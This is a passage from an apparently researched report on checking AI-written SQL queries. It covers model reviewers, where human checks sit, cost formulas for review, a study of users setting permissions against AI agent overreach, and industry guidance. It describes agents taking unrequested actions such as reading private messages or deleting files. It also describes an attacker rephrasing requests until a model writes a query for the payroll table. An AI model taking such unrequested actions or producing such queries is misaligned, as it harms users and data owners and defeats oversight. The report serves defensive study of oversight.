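DecoVal increased the share of errors caught by 7.0 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on which of three OpenAI models reviewed the blocks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was about 15 points. But the same model caught 34% of errors when it judged the whole query as many times as there were blocks and rejected it if it objected even once. Judging more often could therefore account for about nine of the 15 points. Splitting queries into smaller blocks caught more errors but also rejected more correct queries.

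Splitting can also hide an error that spans two blocks. In one case, a join kept rows that had no match, and a later step turned each into an extra row in the result. Each step looked right by itself, but the model rejected the query when given both together. Reviewing the blocks and then the whole query caught 45% of the errors.

How likely an approved query is to be correct depends on how good the queries were before review. Only 20% of the 305 queries were correct, and among those that passed DecoVal's review, about 27% were. If a system instead got 80 of 100 queries right, and the reviewer rejected wrong and correct queries at the same rates, it would reject eight of the 20 wrong queries and about ten of the 80 correct ones. About 15% of the approved queries would still be wrong. In the tests by Alrashed and colleagues, requiring approval from all three methods raised the share of correct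 answers from 73% to 83%, but the system then answered only 59% of the questions.

Review by a model is fairly cheap, though it can be slow. DecoVal's full review cost about eight cents per query, compared with two cents for reading the whole query once. In the Gemini tests, a direct critique took eight seconds and synthetic execution took 51 seconds.

A person may also want to know why a model rejected a query. *TraceSQL* (2026) describes a reviewer that bases its verdict on 67 features, such as whether the query covers each requirement in the question, and keeps the evidence for each feature. On databases it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was 0.645, against 0.583 for a comparable model. Its verdicts are still a weak basis for deciding which queries to run.

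### Errors that the writer and reviewer share

A reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistake as the writer. A model that checks its own work in the same conversation can repeat its earlier reasoning. Alrashed and colleagues therefore use a fresh instance of the model for review, without the writer's reasoning. But the fresh instance has the same training, so it may still misread the same phrase.

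Using several methods helps only if they miss different errors. The results from Alrashed and colleagues allow a simple test. If two methods missed errors independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate shares:

```

if independent          observed
round trip + synthetic execution     0.658 × 0.595 = 0.39          0.40
direct critique + round trip         0.775 × 0.658 = 0.51          0.60
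```

The errors that the round trip misses are largely unrelated to those that synthetic execution misses. Direct critique and the round trip miss more of the same errors, probably because both rely on reading the SQL, while synthetic execution runs it. A second method is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first.

In DecoVal's experiments with models, GPT-6 Luna wrote both the queries and the requirements for the blocks. If it misunderstood the question in the same way both times, a faulty block would match a faulty requirement. All three reviewing models also came from OpenAI, so the experiments don't show whether another company's model would catch more errors. Richardson's combined ratings suggest that mixing models from different companies might help.

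Even two very different models can make the same unstated assumption if neither has the necessary information. Suppose a user wants to include attempts on locked accounts, but the query leaves them out. The round trip would produce "How many logins failed in the last 24 hours?", which matches the request exactly. The query would also pass synthetic execution if the reviewing model assumed that locked accounts don't count.

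### What makes a review work?

Reviewers have to be able to judge what they are shown. Everyone who reviewed DecoVal's blocks knew SQL. A sales manager who doesn't know SQL could understand the requirements in those blocks but couldn't check the code against them. That manager needs to see the choices the query makes in plain language, preferably with some of the rows behind the answer.

Each review question should also be small and specific. "Does this block calculate a threshold for each part?" is easier to answer than "Is this query right?" The PRESS checklist used by librarians divides the review in a similar way.

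Splitting a difficult query into small judgements makes sense for someone who has time to review it, even though it means more decisions. DecoVal's students had two queries to review and no other task, and each block came with a statement of what it should do. The evidence on approval fatigue comes from a different setting, in which Claude Code's users face a stream of mostly safe requests while they are trying to finish something else. It doesn't make sense to interrupt a user for each of an agent's 85 exploratory queries.

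What the reviewer sees may matter as much as who they are. An approval request for the midnight query could show only the SQL and a button. It could also show this:

```
You asked for:   failed logins in the last 24 hours
Period covered:  4 Dec 00:00 to 4 Dec 09:00  (9 hours)
Counted:         1 attempt with the result "failure"
Not counted:     attempts on locked accounts
```

Users don't need to know SQL to notice that a query covers nine hours instead of 24. Ordinary code should work out the period from the query, because a model that confused "today" with "the last 24 hours" when writing the query could do so again when describing it. None of these studies tested a display like this, so a company would need to plant known errors and count how many its users catch.

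## Where should a human check sit, and when is it worth its cost?

A human check belongs where the person can recognise the error and still prevent the harm. A manager can say what a question means but usually can't find a mistake in SQL, and nobody can undo a leak by inspecting the result. A check is worthwhile if, on average, the losses it prevents outweigh the time reviewers spend and the queries they wrongly reject.

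### Five places for a check

Suppose the manager of a company's northern region asks on 4 December, "What was last month's revenue?" The company keeps one row per order in a table called `orders`, and this query gives the right answer:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) - SUM(refunded) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE region = 'North'
  AND order_date >= '2026-11-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-12-01';
```

People can check the system's work at five points, two of them before the manager asks anything:

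| Check | Errors it can catch | What it is too late for | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions in advance | Forbidden reads and changes | Nothing, since it comes before every query | A database administrator, with whoever is responsible for the data |
| Approving a template once | Wrong formulas, joins and fixed filters | Answers already given, if the error comes to light after approval | An analyst who knows the data, with the finance department |
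| Confirming the restated question | A misunderstood request | Exploratory queries the system ran to interpret the request | The person who asked |
| Reading the query before it runs | Wrong columns, filters and joins, and harmful commands | The same exploratory queries | Someone who knows SQL and the schema |
| Inspecting the result before using it | Implausible figures and missing data | Deletions, leaks and the cost of running the query | Someone who knows roughly what to expect |

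Suppose the model leaves out the region filter. The query then adds up revenue for the whole company, which the manager might not have permission to see. If the query runs under the manager's own account and a row rule limits that account to northern orders, the database returns only the northern total. The rule prevents a leak and, in this case, also corrects the answer. It can't prevent any of the next four mistakes, because they involve only data the manager is allowed to read.

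A *template* is a prepared query with gaps for details such as the region and the month. Suppose an analyst writes one that joins `orders` to a table of deliveries. An order that ships in two parcels appears in two rows, so the template counts its revenue twice. A colleague who tests the template on such an order will find the mistake before any manager uses it. If nobody tests it, every manager who asks for revenue gets a figure that is too high, and correcting the template later won't fix the reports they have already written.

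The system might also take "revenue" to mean sales before refunds. It could restate the request as "What was the total value of northern orders in November 2026, before refunds?" The manager can object to "before refunds" without knowing SQL. Wu points out that correcting a misunderstanding at this stage takes only one more turn of conversation, because the system hasn't calculated anything yet.

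A confirmed question protects the manager only if the query matches it. In Wu's design, ordinary code turns the confirmed question into SQL. If a model does this instead, it might write the date condition like this:

```
AND order_date BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'
```

The `order_date` column includes the time of day, so this period ends at 00:00 on 30 November and omits almost all of that day's orders. An analyst who reads the query can spot the mistake. The manager probably can't, and the total won't look odd, because one day is only about 3% of the month. Reading the query is also the last chance to stop a `DELETE`. For actions like that, Wu would let a model influence which action the system proposes, but never which one it executes.

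Finally, the query may be right but the data incomplete. Suppose one store's connection failed on 20 November and its later sales never reached the database. Reading the SQL wouldn't reveal this. If the system shows revenue by store and by day, the manager can see one store drop to zero, but a single total hides the gap. After seeing this, the manager can still keep the wrong figure out of next year's budget. If the result goes straight to a program that sets the budget, this check is possible only if someone adds a pause before the program acts.

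Some of these checks overlap. An analyst who reads the query could also notice the missing region filter or the join to deliveries. But the analyst may not know whether this manager wants refunds included, so the analyst's review doesn't replace the manager's confirmation.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Let *p* be the probability that a query is wrong, *L* the loss if someone uses a wrong result, *d* the share of wrong queries that the reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per query is *p* × *L*. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses cause a loss, but the company pays for every review. Review pays when the second total is smaller:

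```
p × (1 − d) × L + r  <  p × L
                  r  <  p × L − p × (1 − d) × L
                  r  <  p × d × L
```

Suppose one in ten revenue queries is wrong, a wrong figure costs the company $500, and a review takes ten minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. For the catch rate, take the results of Zhang and colleagues' small test with students, 36% for whole queries and 91% for queries split into blocks:

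| Per query | Catch rate 36% | Catch rate 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Loss that review prevents | $18.00 | $45.50 |
| Cost of review | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Net benefit | $8.00 | $35.50 |
| Loss that remains after review | $32.00 | $4.50 |

Both reviews save more than they cost, but the weaker one prevents only a little over a third of the expected loss. A company that introduces the weaker review and then treats every approved figure as correct may end up worse off than before.

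With the same numbers and review time at $60 an hour, reading the whole query is worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 minutes, and checking it in blocks only if it takes less than about 45. The students' median times were between 8 and 16 minutes, so either review would probably be worth its cost here. But if a wrong figure cost only $100, the better review would cost $10 and prevent $9.10 of loss.

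The manager's confirmation is much cheaper. If it takes 15 seconds, it costs 25 cents at the same hourly rate, so it pays for itself if it prevents one $500 mistake in every 2,000 requests.

Reviewers also reject some correct queries. Each wrong rejection has a cost, *c*, because the manager waits and someone has to look at the query again. If the reviewer rejects a share *f* of correct queries, the condition becomes:

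```
p × d × L  >  r + (1 − p) × f × c
```

The strictest automatic method in Zhang and colleagues' tests caught 91% of errors but also rejected 74% of correct queries. If 90% of queries are correct and each wrong rejection costs $20, wrong rejections add an average of $13.32 per query (0.9 × 0.74 × $20). If each wrong rejection cost more than about $68, the method would cost more than it saved, even if it were free to run.

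A gentler model can instead decide which queries a person needs to read. Suppose it catches 40% of errors, rejects 13% of correct queries and costs eight cents, like the model that reviewed DecoVal's blocks. It would send about 16% of queries to the analyst. If the analyst then recognises 91% of the wrong ones among them and clears all the correct ones, the net benefit per query is:

| Loss from a wrong result | Analyst reviews every query | Analyst reviews only those the model rejects |
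|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$0.90 | +$1.99 |
| $500 | +$35.50 | +$16.55 |

The two arrangements break even at a loss of about $153. Above that, the errors the model lets through cost more than the analyst time it saves. This assumes that the analyst judges the queries the model rejects as accurately as any others, which may not be true if the analyst comes to rely on the model.

### Where the formula breaks down

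The formula uses average losses, so it can mislead when a single loss would be ruinous. Suppose a query has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying records worth $1 million, with no backup. The expected loss is $10, so a review that catches 91% of such queries prevents an average of $9.10 in losses and isn't worth $10 by the formula. But over 10,000 unreviewed queries, the chance of losing the records is almost 10%. If that would bankrupt the company, it makes no sense to accept the risk to save 90 cents per query. A working backup or a read-only account is better than either reviewing each query or accepting the risk, since it reduces *L* for every query.

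The formula also treats each query as a separate event. Suppose 1,000 requests use the same template, there is a 10% chance that the template is wrong, and each wrong answer costs $5. Reviewing every request would prevent an average loss of about 46 cents per request, so it would never pay. Reviewing the template once, at the same catch rate, would prevent an average loss of $455. The template's 1,000 answers would also be either all right or all wrong, whereas if a model wrote 1,000 separate queries with the same error rate, about 100 would be wrong. A second review by the same analyst adds little protection, because someone who overlooked the doubled deliveries once will probably overlook them again.

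Companies rarely know *p*. They can work backwards instead and ask how high it must be for review to pay:

```
p  >  r / (d × L)
```

With a $10 review and a $500 loss, the break-even error rate is 5.6% at the lower catch rate and 2.2% at the higher one. By the earlier 3/n estimate, a company would need about 140 randomly chosen questions without a mistake to be reasonably sure that its error rate is below 2.2%. Without such a test, review is the safer assumption. Estimating *p* separately for different kinds of question is also useful. A simple count with a 1% error rate wouldn't justify a $10 review, while a query with several joins and a 40% error rate would justify spending up to $182 at the higher catch rate. The system's confidence score could supply *p* for each query, but only if it is calibrated.

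The formula doesn't work for attackers, because they don't send average queries. Someone who wants the payroll table can keep rephrasing the request until the model writes the query, and can choose a version that a reviewer is likely to approve. For that query, *p* is close to 1 and *d* may be close to 0, whatever the company measured on ordinary questions. Permissions set in advance are more useful than review here, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

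### Do people set useful limits in advance?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what happens when ordinary users set an AI agent's permissions. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

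One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

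| | User approves each action | Model decides when to ask | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustments, the people who set rules blocked unrequested actions 20.1 percentage points less often than those who approved each action, with a margin of error of 12 points. The gap with the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

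The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They usually agreed when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Reading private information is the clearest case, because none of the user's tasks required it. A "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested read without interfering with those tasks. But participants didn't know that when they set their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

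People with "ask" rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received no requests, so the comparison can't establish that setting a rule made people less careful afterwards. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a company can't judge its permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

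Setting rules also saved little time. People who used them spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything. This difference could be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, because users set the rules only once.

The experiment was a single session of about 11 minutes with no real money or data at stake. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The four categories were also broad, so "Never delete anything" would have stopped a deletion the user wanted, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions.

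None of this is evidence against database permissions, which either let an account read the payroll table or don't, with no "ask" option. The "never" rules in the experiment worked the same way and blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. The results suggest that someone who knows what a job requires should set firm limits in advance, so that users don't have to revisit the decision while they work.

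What enforces the rules also matters. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an assistant's tools into categories from their descriptions and then applies the user's rules, though the experiment used fixed categories. In a simulation, the program let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. It also labels each tool as a whole, so a tool that runs any SQL gets the same label whether the query reads a table or empties it, whereas a database checks each statement.

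### Official guidance and product defaults

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, keeps a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. It released the current edition in August (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, reports that "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Data on real incidents now count for 25% of the ranking, and both these data and the expert vote supported the rise.

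OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends nearly the same remedies as the previous edition. It advises developers to limit a model's tools and permissions, run each request with the user's own permissions, and require human approval for high-impact actions. In one of its examples, a tool meant only to read data connects to the database through an account that can also insert, update and delete. It also recommends that the systems receiving a request, not the model, decide whether to allow it.

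This advice reserves human approval for a small number of actions, which makes sense because people quickly tire of approving things. But a request for last month's revenue would not usually count as a high-impact action, so a system could follow all of this advice and still give the northern manager a wrong total. The 2026 list's entry on misinformation addresses that problem more directly. As Citadelo summarises it, developers should separate generating an output from acting on it, and verify the claims in between.

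The Model Context Protocol, the standard that many assistants use to reach databases, has broader but weaker wording on approval. Its *Tools* page (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a model's use of a tool. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The page also leaves interface design to developers, so a product can comply with the protocol without asking anyone for approval. The specification does require servers to have proper access controls and validate every input.

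The specification also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the tool runs, so that they can notice if data is about to leak. For many database tools, the input is the query. One of the specification's examples, `execute_sql`, takes a region and some SQL. An analyst could check that input, but the northern manager would see only code. To give the manager an informed choice, the developer would have to add a plain-language restatement of the query, which the specification doesn't require.

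Microsoft's security products offer checks before and after a query runs. When an analyst makes a request, Security Copilot's query assistant writes a KQL query, with a link to an explanation labelled "See the logic behind the query". Microsoft tells the analyst to review the query, then either run it or add it to the editor to change it first.

However, the "Run generated query automatically" setting removes that pause. The instructions describe a review, but Microsoft also explains what happens if a user deselects the setting, which suggests that it may be on by default. A security team that relies on its analysts to read each query should therefore check this setting.

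Microsoft now starts users in the Threat Hunting Agent by default, and analysts who want the query assistant have to switch the agent off. For both, Microsoft recommends checking the accuracy of complex queries that combine joins, filters and aggregation. With the query assistant, an analyst can do this before the query runs. The agent runs its queries first, so the analyst can check them only afterwards. By then the search has already incurred its cost, but the analyst can still find a wrong filter before closing an investigation because of it.
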